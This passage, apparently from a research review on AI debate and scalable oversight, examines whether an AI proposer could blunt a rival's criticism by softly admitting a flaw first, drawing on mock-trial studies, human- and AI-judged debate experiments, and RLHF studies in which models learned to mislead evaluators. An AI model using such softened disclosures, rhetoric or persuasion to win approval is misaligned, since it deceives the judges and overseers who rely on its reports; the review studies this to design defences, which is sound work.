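| Legal case | 47.8 | 46.4 | 42.2 to 49.2 |
| Job application | 66.7 | 53.2 | 41.9 to 47.9 |
| Dating | 58.9 | 50.3 | 51.2 to 62.1 |

In the legal case, the damaging fact hardly hurt the person even when somebody else revealed it, so there was little harm for an admission to reduce. The admission's failure to help there is weak evidence about real disputes. About 16% of the students who had read the damaging fact in that case could not recall it later. The experiment's 25-page booklet also visibly frustrated some participants, and Kotowski had to hand back 33 of the 180 booklets because they were so incomplete.

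The job application is more informative because the theft did matter. Applicants who admitted it were significantly less persuasive than those whose theft never came up. They also scored lower than applicants whose theft someone else revealed, although that difference could be due to chance. With such a judge, A would lose heavily by admitting a flaw that B might have missed, and would gain nothing if B found it. Perhaps theft is so relevant to handling a bank's money that admitting it cannot make it seem minor. If so, admissions would help A least with the most serious flaws.

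In the dating situation, people who admitted the fact without rebutting it scored significantly higher (about 62) than those who added a rebuttal (about 54). Admitting the fact without a rebuttal also did better in the trial about drinking and driving.

### Whether to volunteer a fact one can't answer

Stanchi nevertheless advises lawyers to volunteer a damaging fact only when they have a direct answer to it and are confident that the other side will raise it. The advice to have an answer is based mainly on research outside the courtroom on *two-sided messages*, which mention points both for and against the speaker's position. Messages that raise an opposing point and refute it persuade best, followed by messages that ignore it, and then by messages that raise it without refuting it.

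This is consistent with the mock trial, where the plain admission did better only than having the prosecutor bring up the drinking. Silence beat admission when jurors never heard about the drinking, and a reader whose message ignores a drawback is in the same position as those jurors. An unanswered admission can therefore be worse than silence but better than exposure by an opponent, so a softened disclosure is worth the risk when an opponent would otherwise reveal the fact.

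A's line about restarts includes a fix but no rebuttal, so it falls between a refuted and an unrefuted point. Stanchi describes similar advertisements. A printed toothpaste advertisement said that buyers might dislike the colour but would love the taste, and it did better than one that mentioned only good points. A printed beer advertisement that mentioned more calories and a higher price also did better than a one-sided version. A television commercial for another toothpaste, which mentioned only average whitening, did worse than its one-sided version. Stanchi suggests that this kind of indirect answer may work better in writing, which is how A would submit its plan.

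Political speakers seem more credible when they refute the opposing points they raise, but sellers in advertisements seem more credible simply for mentioning a drawback. Refuting the drawback adds no credibility, perhaps because people expect a seller to have an answer for everything. A judge who knows that A gains from approval may see A as a seller. Just mentioning the restarts could then make A more credible than arguing at length that they don't matter.

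In the review's only study of legal professionals, James Stratman asked court clerks to think aloud as they read briefs in a dispute over environmental fines. The clerks rejected about 70% of the lawyers' supporting cases and thought the one-sided arguments unfair. Stratman blamed the lawyers' refusal to concede anything. Stanchi thinks part of the problem was that one lawyer discussed unfavourable cases at length without explaining why they shouldn't decide the matter. One dispute is too little evidence to settle who is right, but it suggests that experienced readers notice when lawyers leave unfavourable points unanswered.

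### Explaining the admission instead of the flaw

More recent work looks at what people should include in an admission. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Nguyen and others (2021) in which detailed admissions helped a wrongdoer's reputation more than vague ones. That finding should discourage people from softening their admissions, but the 2024 paper also shows that they can gain trust by adding a different sort of detail.

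In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. Some learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from Brian. In some versions Brian explained why he was going public, saying that he didn't want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty was unjust. In others he described the extensive investigation that had uncovered the donation. One version included both.

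Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled this experiment with five others, some of them about a doctor who had committed malpractice. Either explanation made the person seem more trustworthy and credible than a bare admission did, though no more expert. In the main experiment, the account of the investigation didn't mention moral reflection, but students who read it rated Brian 6.46 out of 9 for having thought carefully about the morality of the case, compared with 4.93 among those who read the bare admission.

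Neither explanation told readers more about the offence. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues see this as useful for someone who has to speak before all the facts are known. It would be equally useful to a proposer that knows the facts and prefers to leave them out. A could write that its stress tests showed that the controller sometimes needs a manual restart, and that it was reporting this because the city deserved candour. The judge might trust A more without knowing how often the controller fails. To guard against this, the contest rules could require a proposer that discloses a flaw to give the failure rate and the test results behind it.

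### When the opponent has something worse

The opponent in these mock trials never followed an admission with a more serious version of the same fact. When the prosecutor spoke after the defence, he repeated the convictions or the drinking that jurors already knew about. The driver who said he had not drunk enough to be intoxicated could not be contradicted, because the blood test had failed. The water plant case would be like a trial in which the driver admits to "a couple of drinks" and the prosecutor then produces a bar bill for eight drinks.

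Jurors who had already decided that the drinking was unimportant might see the bill as more evidence on a minor point and still go easy on him. But they decided that because he was willing to bring the drinking up, and the bill would show that he had been unwilling to mention most of it. Jurors who noticed this would have no reason left to treat the drinking lightly and a new reason to distrust him.

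In *I cheated, but only a little*, Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) studied people who cheated and then confessed to only part of it. According to Medical Xpress (2014), participants found a full confession more believable than a partial one, and a partial one more believable than no confession. If judges respond in the same way, they would believe A more after a softened disclosure than after silence, but less than after a full disclosure. This ranking concerns belief in the confession itself, so it doesn't show how people would treat a partial confessor once somebody else had proved the rest.

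In the earlier worked example, a softened disclosure left the judge's belief in the plan at 0.51 after B's critique, compared with 0.37 if A had kept quiet. Suppose B also shows the judge how much A understated the problem, and the judge trusts A less as a result. If this loss of trust divides the judge's odds that the plan is good by a further 1.8, it cancels A's advantage. With any larger loss, A would have done better to say nothing.

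No experiment has measured the penalty for being caught understating a damaging fact. When the prosecutor accused the defendant of manipulation, findings of guilt returned to about the level they reached without the admission, with no clear sign of an extra penalty. But he accused the defendant only of timing the admission to his advantage, and jurors may react more strongly to someone who has misled them about the facts. A new mock trial could test this by having the driver say nothing, admit to two drinks or admit to all eight, with the prosecutor producing the same bill for eight drinks each time. If understating works, jurors should convict least often when the driver admits to two drinks.

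The researchers would need to run this trial with both attentive and distracted jurors. The penalty depends on jurors comparing what A admitted with what B proved, which distracted jurors may not do. If Howard and colleagues are right that volunteering a fact works mainly on distracted people, the jurors most likely to accept a softened disclosure would also be the least likely to notice that A had understated the flaw.

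## Experiments with people judging AI debates

The mock jurors read scripts that researchers had written for human lawyers. In newer experiments, people judge arguments that AI systems wrote, which is closer to a contest between proposers. Two test whether a second AI's reply helps people find the right answer. If the reply doesn't help, a proposer has little reason to blunt it. A third tests whether rhetoric can sway people even when an opponent replies. None of them includes an admission like A's line about restarts.

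### What a second AI adds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. In the debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

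*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made the same comparison with unfamiliar questions about science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. People chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments, and chose again.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
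|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser resembles proposer A in a contest where no rival answers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges gave up a correct answer in about half of the 140 sessions where the adviser argued against it, and kept a wrong answer in 81% of the 90 sessions where the adviser supported it. A second AI prevented many of these mistakes, at least among judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the two formats.

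In the science and technology experiment, 19 of the 92 people who read a debate switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 people who heard one adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet average confidence rose more in the one-adviser group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68. An unopposed proposer may therefore make a judge more confident in a plan without making the judge better informed about it.

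The people who read a debate on science and technology, however, started below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. Their final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing, although the improvement was statistically significant. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 35 were still wrong after the debate. A would benefit from blunting B's reply, but might often win without doing so.

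### Rhetoric in detective-story debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by changing how it argues. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. Each debater described the facts, made its accusation, and then answered the other side. The 369 participants each read one debate, without the original story, and said which side was accusing the real culprit. They earned an extra 50 cents for a correct answer.

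Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate for each story and then made altered versions of it. In each altered version, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric:

- *anchoring*, which treats one early point as the standard for judging everything said later;
- *fallacies*, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options;
- *jargon*, which dresses ordinary facts in legal or forensic language;
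- *verbosity*, which makes the argument longer by adding another reason.

The side accusing the culprit used the rhetoric in some debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. With two versions of every combination, there were 64 altered debates and 4 plain ones.

The rhetoric moved judgments towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for each kind were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was significant by itself. Only about 75 people saw each kind, which is too few to tell which kinds worked or whether any failed.

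The opponent's speeches were identical in the plain and altered versions. The experiment therefore comes close to the comparison that matters for inoculation, in which judges read the same criticism after different statements from the side it attacks. Verbosity fits this comparison least well, because a verbose debater gave the judge an additional reason with its own supporting facts, and more evidence may properly sway a judge. The other three kinds of alteration averaged about 8 points, so verbosity doesn't account for the overall result.

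Keeping the opponent's speeches fixed also prevented the opponent from pointing out the trick, as a real rival could. In the mock trial about drinking and driving, an accusation of manipulation canceled most of the benefit of an early admission. For this reason, 8.6 points may overstate what the same rhetoric would achieve in an open contest.

Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the rhetoric and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. Because the rhetoric had already worked on at least one AI judge, the result probably overestimates how much ordinary rhetoric sways people. But it may be a low estimate of what a trained proposer could do, since learning from approval involves a similar selection,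 with many more attempts and with human judges as the test.

People rarely noticed the rhetoric. About 55% of those who read an altered debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% could say which side had used the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

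Even in the plain debates, people picked the real culprit only about 51% of the time, no better than chance. One reason may be that the script gave both sides the same number of points to make, and both had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality. The rules also forbade new evidence in the final speeches. In the water plant case, B's strength is that it has test logs that A left out, and the detective stories contain nothing comparable.

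### How close the rhetoric comes to a softened disclosure

Anchoring is the closest of the four. In Liu and colleagues' courtroom example, a speaker concedes that the defence's later evidence deserves consideration but says it doesn't displace an inconsistency in the alibi. A could similarly argue that the real question is whether the controller can be restarted, and that B's tests, though worth considering, show that it can. The judge would then weigh B's logs against a question A had chosen.

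A's original line could also anchor the judge's estimate of the failure rate. A judge who reads "occasional" might imagine a rate of 5%, then move only part of the way towards B's figure after seeing the logs. This would produce the error described earlier, in which the judge's final estimate is 10% instead of 25%.

But the anchor in the detective debates was one of the speaker's best points against a suspect, never a weakness in the speaker's own case. A softened disclosure might work, among other ways, by making the judge think the speaker is honest or feel that the opponent's criticism is already familiar. Repeating a strong point gives the judge no reason for either reaction. The debaters also repeated the anchor after the opponent had spoken, whereas A might mention restarts only once.

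A straw man and a softened disclosure both distort the criticism that the judge hears, but in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues told the debater to make the opponent's claim broader or more extreme, so that it would be easier to refute. In the water plant case, a straw man would be "B wants you to believe that this controller never works", which seven successful tests out of ten would refute. A softened disclosure makes the flaw sound too small to worry about, so it needs no refutation.

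The timing also differs. A debater can distort only a claim that the opponent has made or is known to hold, while A makes its admission before B has said anything. The straw man was also one of seven fallacies in the experiment, so if the researchers used them equally often, only about 11 people read a debate containing a straw man.

### Whether it helps to speak first

The effect of a softened disclosure depends on whether it comes before or after the rival's criticism, so it matters which side gained from the rhetoric. In each story, the same side always spoke first, and Liu and colleagues report how often people chose that side.

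| Who used the rhetoric | People | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The headline figure of 8.6 points is half the gap between the last two rows, and it averages two very different results. First speakers who used the rhetoric did slightly worse than first speakers in the plain debates, while second speakers who used it gained 21 points. Because A speaks before B, the first result is the relevant one, and it provides no evidence that the rhetoric would help A.

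The result doesn't show that the rhetoric would fail either. With only 72 people in the plain debates, the first speaker's measured loss of 4 points could be consistent with a true gain of up to about 9. First speakers were also already winning most of the plain debates, which left them less room to improve.

In the same table, people seem to favour whoever speaks first. The first speaker won 63% of verdicts in the two stories where it was right, and 59% in the two where it was wrong. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial order effect, but they never reversed the speaking order within a story, so the first speakers may have had better material. The stories' difficulty doesn't obviously explain the result, because each pair had one story that readers of the full text on the mystery website found fairly easy and one they found hard. However, the participants saw only the debaters'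 versions, and four stories are too few to rule out chance differences in how the debates were scripted.

Evidence from AI judges suggests the opposite. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared *simultaneous* debates, in which both sides write each round without seeing the other's new argument, with *sequential* debates, in which the second debater reads the first's argument before replying. In sequential debates, the only judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models, by more than chance could explain.

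A natural explanation is that the second debater has one more opportunity to attack, and nobody can answer its last speech. If human judges behave in the same way, speaking after A would help B counter any preemption by A. B would know exactly what A had admitted and could build its critique around what A had understated.

The result is hard to apply to human judges of plans, partly because the questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no correct answer. The second debater may also have had an advantage unrelated to order. The first debater chose which side to argue after reading a description of a judge whose views were likely to clash with its own, and it often chose the side that this judge would like. The actual judge had no such views and was told to be objective. The second debater was therefore often left with the side that the first had originally believed in, and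 Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. In sequential debates, the judge also picked the same answer to a question about 86% of the time regardless of who argued for it, so having the better side could be a large advantage.

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) reports that the first speaker has the most influence when AI models debate each other and then vote, with no separate judge. It also cites an experiment by Zhang and others in which the viewpoints that models read later had more influence. Order seems to matter in most of these settings, but whether earlier or later arguments have more influence depends on the procedure. Only Liu and colleagues' experiment had human judges.

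The science and technology experiment avoided the problem by using simultaneous debates and showing the two sides' arguments in both orders. This is sensible for measuring whether debate helps, but it meant that neither side could present its version of a point first within a round. The experiment's encouraging result is therefore weak evidence about contests in which A publishes a full plan and B responds to it.

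### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary what the first speaker says about a real flaw and keep the rest of the plan the same. In the water plant example, A's plan would come in three versions.

| Version | What the plan says about the backup controller |
|---|---|
| Omitted | A neutral sentence of similar length |
| Softened | It may need an occasional manual restart |
| Full | It failed in 3 of 10 power cuts, and someone must then restart it by hand |

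Each judge would read one version and then B's critique. As in the test of discernment suggested earlier, half the judges would read an accurate critique and half would read one that claims 9 failures in 10. Both critiques should come with the same log of ten power cuts, showing three failures, because even a careful judge could not catch B exaggerating without something to check the claim against.

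The experiment measures how much weight judges give to the critique. For each version of the plan, it therefore needs another group of judges who read no critique. Comparing approval with and without the critique shows the factor by which the critique reduces the odds of approval. In the worked example, this factor was 4 when the proposer stayed silent and 2 when it made a softened admission.

An admission already gives judges some of B's information, so a smaller effect from B's critique isn't always a mistake by the judges. The decisive comparison is between final approval rates among judges who read the accurate critique. If more of them approve the plan after a softened admission than after silence, the admission has protected the plan even though the judges now know about the flaw in full. If approval is also higher after a full admission than after silence, being candid itself makes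 judges more lenient, as it seems to have done in the drinking-and-driving trial.

Judges should also estimate the failure rate, recall B's figure, and rate how honest each side seemed. Their answers would help to distinguish the ways a softened disclosure might work. These questions have to come after the decision, because asking them earlier would draw attention to the comparison that an inoculated judge fails to make.

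The number of judges depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose half the judges approve the plan when A omits the flaw and 60% approve it when A softens it, both after the accurate critique. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

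where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The first term is about 7.85, so

*n* = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Comparing the three versions under the accurate critique would take 1,155 judges. Adding the exaggerated critique would bring the total to 2,310, and adding the groups that read no critique would bring it to 3,465. The full design would cost about $15,600 in basic pay at the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant.

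| Approval after silence | Approval after softening | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 37% | 51% | about 180 to 195 |

The last row uses the figures from the worked example, so an effect that large would take fairly few judges to detect. An experiment with about 150 people per group, roughly the number who read debates with rhetoric on each side in Liu and colleagues' study, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Asking each judge for a probability instead of a yes or no would reduce the number of judges needed. If those probabilities had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 judges per group could detect a 10-point difference in the average.

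Showing that softening affects the two critiques differently would take more people, because it means comparing one difference with another. This roughly doubles the number needed in each group, to about 780 for a 10-point gap.

These numbers are based on each judge giving one independent verdict. Rahman and colleagues had each participant judge several claims, which is cheaper, but one plan per judge is safer because a person who has caught a proposer understating a flaw will read the next plan differently. The experiment should spread judges over many plans and show every version of each plan equally often, so that one unusually persuasive script can't determine the result.

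B's critique should be identical across the three versions at first, so that only A's wording varies. In a second round, B could quote A's admission beside the logs. This would show how much of any protection remains when the rival can point out the understatement. Rivals could not do this in the detective debates because the speeches were fixed.

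## Tests of language models as judges and as proposers

The missing experiment would need hundreds of human judges per group. Running it on language models would cost far less, and the results would matter in their own right because AI evaluators may screen critiques before a human sees them. Developers may also train proposers on AI judges' verdicts, since human verdicts are slow and expensive. No direct test on models has turned up either, but several studies cover parts of the question.

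### AI reviewers and the limitations that authors admit

Researchers who submit papers are in much the same position as proposer A. They want a reviewer's approval, and they often admit some limitations of their work before the reviewer can find them. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 500 papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Each paper stated its own limitations, and they counted how many key points in each review matched them. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Reviews by three other models of the time also overlapped more than human reviews did.

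One of the papers described a way of training language models. It acknowledged that it had relied mainly on one measure of quality, had not tested the largest models and could not explain why the method worked. The AI review listed all three as weaknesses.

Ye and colleagues worry that authors could exploit this habit by admitting only trivial or easily fixed flaws. An author might write that the paper lacks a test on dataset A, run that test while the paper is under review, and have the result ready when the reviewer asks for it. The minor flaw would take up space in the review that should have gone to a serious one.

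The researchers measured overlap, but they did not add or remove admissions to test whether scores changed or a later critique lost force. The human figure is also hard to interpret. A human reviewer might leave out an admitted limitation because it is minor or because the authors have "already covered" it, and the second reaction would help A.

The AI reviewers took the admissions seriously enough to repeat them, so the danger is that they stop looking for other flaws. In a contest, B looks for those flaws, but an AI evaluator that combines critiques for a human could still omit what B found. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents look for a paper's limitations and another merges their findings and removes duplicates. If such a system treated "an occasional manual restart" and "failed in 3 of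 10 power cuts" as the same point, the human might see only the milder version.

To build their reference data, Al Azher and colleagues also had a model merge authors' admissions with reviewers' criticisms, and asked three graduate students to check 500 samples. The students confirmed that the merging added nothing new, but they were not asked whether it had dropped anything. It could have dropped many limitations, since the papers contained 6 or 7 on average and the reviewers' comments supplied another 10 to 12.

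*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did test how stating limitations affects scores, using much newer models. On 21 papers, it lowered a paper's score by at most 0.1 percentile points with a GPT reviewer and 0.8 points with Claude Opus 5.5 (the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals), so the penalty from these reviewers is small, if there is one. If an admission did not lower A's score and also weakened B's critique, A would benefit from making it at almost any risk of exposure. The paper did not test whether admissions weaken a later critique.

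Newer Claude models also praise admissions more often. Opus 4.6 listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 18% of its reviews, while models from Opus 5 onwards did so in 50% to 67%. A reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether an admission is complete, so A's line about restarts might earn the same praise as a full disclosure.

Some of these reviewers already knew some of the papers they were likely to see. Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of 60 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone. A reviewer that remembers a paper may pay little attention to how the paper describes its flaws, which could hide an effect. But two GPT-6 models recognized none of the 60, so memory is a less likely explanation for the GPT result.

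### A passing remark to a judge that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could gather their own evidence, which ought to make them harder to sway. The judges decided whether another AI agent had completed a task and, depending on the task, could run code, query a database or search the web. Each judge assessed about 980 pieces of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note that contradicted this verdict, had the judge assess the work three more times, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

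In the mildest version, the writer of the note said they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. That note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and sets of tasks, or 8% with all verdicts pooled. A confident note from a supposed expert overturned 31%, or 26% pooled.

Part of the smaller effect may be ordinary inconsistency. Taking the majority of three assessments reduces chance reversals but doesn't remove them. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a task, a second set of three assessments would produce a wrong majority about 10% of the time even without a note. If the judge is right 90% of the time, this falls to about 3%. Inconsistency can't explain why the confident note had about three times the effect of the mild one.

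How the judges used their evidence is more relevant to inoculation than how often they changed their verdicts. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database, as the task required. It then marked the work as a failure because of the note's claim that an expert had found the agent unsuccessful. The two Claude judges similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% to 75% of their wrong reversals. They also changed correct verdicts more often after longer investigations.

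In other cases the note changed how a judge interpreted a fact. An agent identifying musical instruments in a museum called one a huqin, but the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge considered this close enough without the note, but called it incorrect when given the note, despite finding the same information. In the water plant case, a judge could read B's logs, correctly record 3 failures in 10 power cuts, and still interpret them as the occasional restarts A had mentioned.

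A's remark would probably have a weaker effect than these notes. Brown and colleagues tested the source and position of a note separately. Notes from a human expert swayed the judge most, and A is an interested party. A note placed inside the record of the agent's work, much as A's remark would sit inside the plan, had a little over half the effect it had in the judge's instructions.

On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success (53% against 14% on web research). A is competing for approval, so it would have to move the judge toward a verdict of success, which was harder on those four sets. On software repair, claims of success overturned more (36% against 21%), perhaps because the agents' work came with tests it had passed. A plan full of A's own favourable test results might resemble the software repair tasks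 more than the others.

### Inoculation messages given to models

Other researchers have given language models the kind of message that psychologists use to inoculate people. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five models each read 196 false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests and wrong information about schedules. Each notice had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. The model first rated how credible the notice was, and then a user asked it to act on the notice using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars.

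The researchers repeated this with every model after a plain warning about misleading information, and again after two versions of the warning that added examples. Compared with unrelated text of the same length, the plain warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. Neither version with examples did better than the plain warning in any of them. If the warning provides most of the protection, A's remark should inoculate such a model poorly, because it contains a weakened criticism but no warning.

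The warning could also make a model reject genuine information. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. A judge that reacted this way to a warning about exaggerated criticism might dismiss B's logs along with the exaggerations.

Kanaan and colleagues also had three models rate genuine public information and text that other models had generated. On Llama 3.1 8B, several messages, including one unrelated to misinformation, moved response bias by about 0.3 but barely changed how well the model separated the two kinds of text. On Gemma 2 27B, an unrelated message lowered ratings of genuine information by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of generated text by 0.19. The proposed experiment would therefore need its neutral sentence with AI judges too, since almost any extra text might shift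 the verdict.

The generated texts were a poor test of spotting falsehoods, because an audit of 150 of them found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false. The false notices are better evidence, and there both the warning and the examples improved the models' ability to tell false notices from genuine ones.

But the models still carried out harmful requests in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy. Omitting the rating question raised harmful actions by 15 points on average, so asking it made the models more careful. An AI judge might likewise call B's critique credible and still approve A's plan, and asking for its opinion of the critique first could change its decision.

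The messages in this study warned about false information. No one has tested whether a message can make a model or a person discount a single true criticism.

### Training on human approval

A proposer must also learn to write softened disclosures, and training on judges' approval might teach it to. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers typically train a second program, called a reward model, to predict them.

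Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects a model's mistakes. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. They used two reward models for this task, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote computer programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests.

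After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, although it was correct hardly more often. People also accepted far more of the wrong answers.

| | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
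| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Nobody had told the models to mislead. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the story, and stopped contradicting itself when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before training.

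A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes how natural this result was. According to the critique, the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so training could reward answers only for sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

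Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, but restored the full text and made other changes, including using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

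Both sides' evidence fits the idea that training teaches persuasion when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts. For proposers, this means that if the judges whose approvals train A never see test logs, A can earn as much reward by writing "occasional" as by giving an accurate rate. If B's logs are available and the judge uses them properly, the reward favours a controller that works.

Wen and colleagues measured correctness, approval and the evaluators' errors, but not how often the models admitted flaws or how severe they made those flaws sound. Their results make it plausible that training can produce misleading arguments without anyone intending it, but they provide little evidence about inoculation in particular.

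### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the more popular message. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both.

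Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems. The figures below are for the second method.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

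The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. Problems, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, with Llama's social media posts the exception.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. If the checker saw one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its posts containing disinformation went from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. The study also didn't test whether the misleading sentences themselves persuaded the audience. Qwen's sales pitches gained almost no extra votes from training, even though more of them were misleading.

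The simulated audience predicted real people's preferences well in the one case El and Zou checked. It preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. Training on AI judges may therefore teach a proposer what works on humans.

A pitch for a watch case comes closest to the wording of a softened disclosure. The untrained model didn't mention the material. After the simpler training, the model wrote that the case used "high-quality materials". After the other training, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not say. "High-quality materials" is vague in the same way as "occasional", because it is hard to prove false. But it exaggerates a strength, unlike A's line, which understates a weakness.

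El and Zou didn't check for admissions of flaws, and their setup gave the models little reason to make any. An admission made in advance has value only if someone might expose the flaw, and although the messages competed side by side, neither could include criticism of the other. Wen and colleagues' models had no opponent. Training without a rival's criticism would, if anything, teach a proposer to leave its flaws out.

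### When a rival can answer

A rival that exposes flaws could change what training rewards. Suppose 10% of A's plans contain a softened admission of a flaw, and these win 55% of their comparisons with plans that don't mention the flaw. If the developer keeps the winner of each pair, 10.9% of the kept plans contain a softened admission. If the model then imitates the kept plans exactly and the process repeats, softened admissions appear in half its plans after 23 rounds. With no rival, plans with a softened admission might win only 49% of these comparisons, and the same process would slowly remove the admissions.

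Real training is more complicated, because a model generalizes from what it imitates and learns many other habits at the same time. It might learn to admit flaws frankly if judges rewarded that more. If an AI judge praised candour without checking it, that could also encourage soft admissions when no rival was present, although a judge that praises candour in its review may not give a higher score.

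Researchers could find out by training proposers on plans with planted flaws of known severity. Half would face a rival that had the test results and could reply, and the other half would face no critic. The researchers would record how often each proposer mentioned the flaw. They could also ask people who had read only the plan how often they expected the controller to fail, and compare the answers with the true failure rate. If proposers learn to soften their descriptions of flaws when they compete, those with a rival should mention the flaws more often than the others, but readers should still expect far fewer than 3 failures in 10 power cuts.

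## Tests of countermeasures

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy for softened disclosure in a contest between proposers. Most remedies tested on related problems use warnings, experience or instructions to try to change how the judge reads. Changes to the contest's rules have less evidence behind them, though some look more promising.

### Warning people about the tactic

*Metainoculation* means warning people that someone is about to use an inoculation message on them. The instructions for a contest could include a warning to the judge that a proposer may mention a flaw in its plan mildly so that later criticism seems less important.

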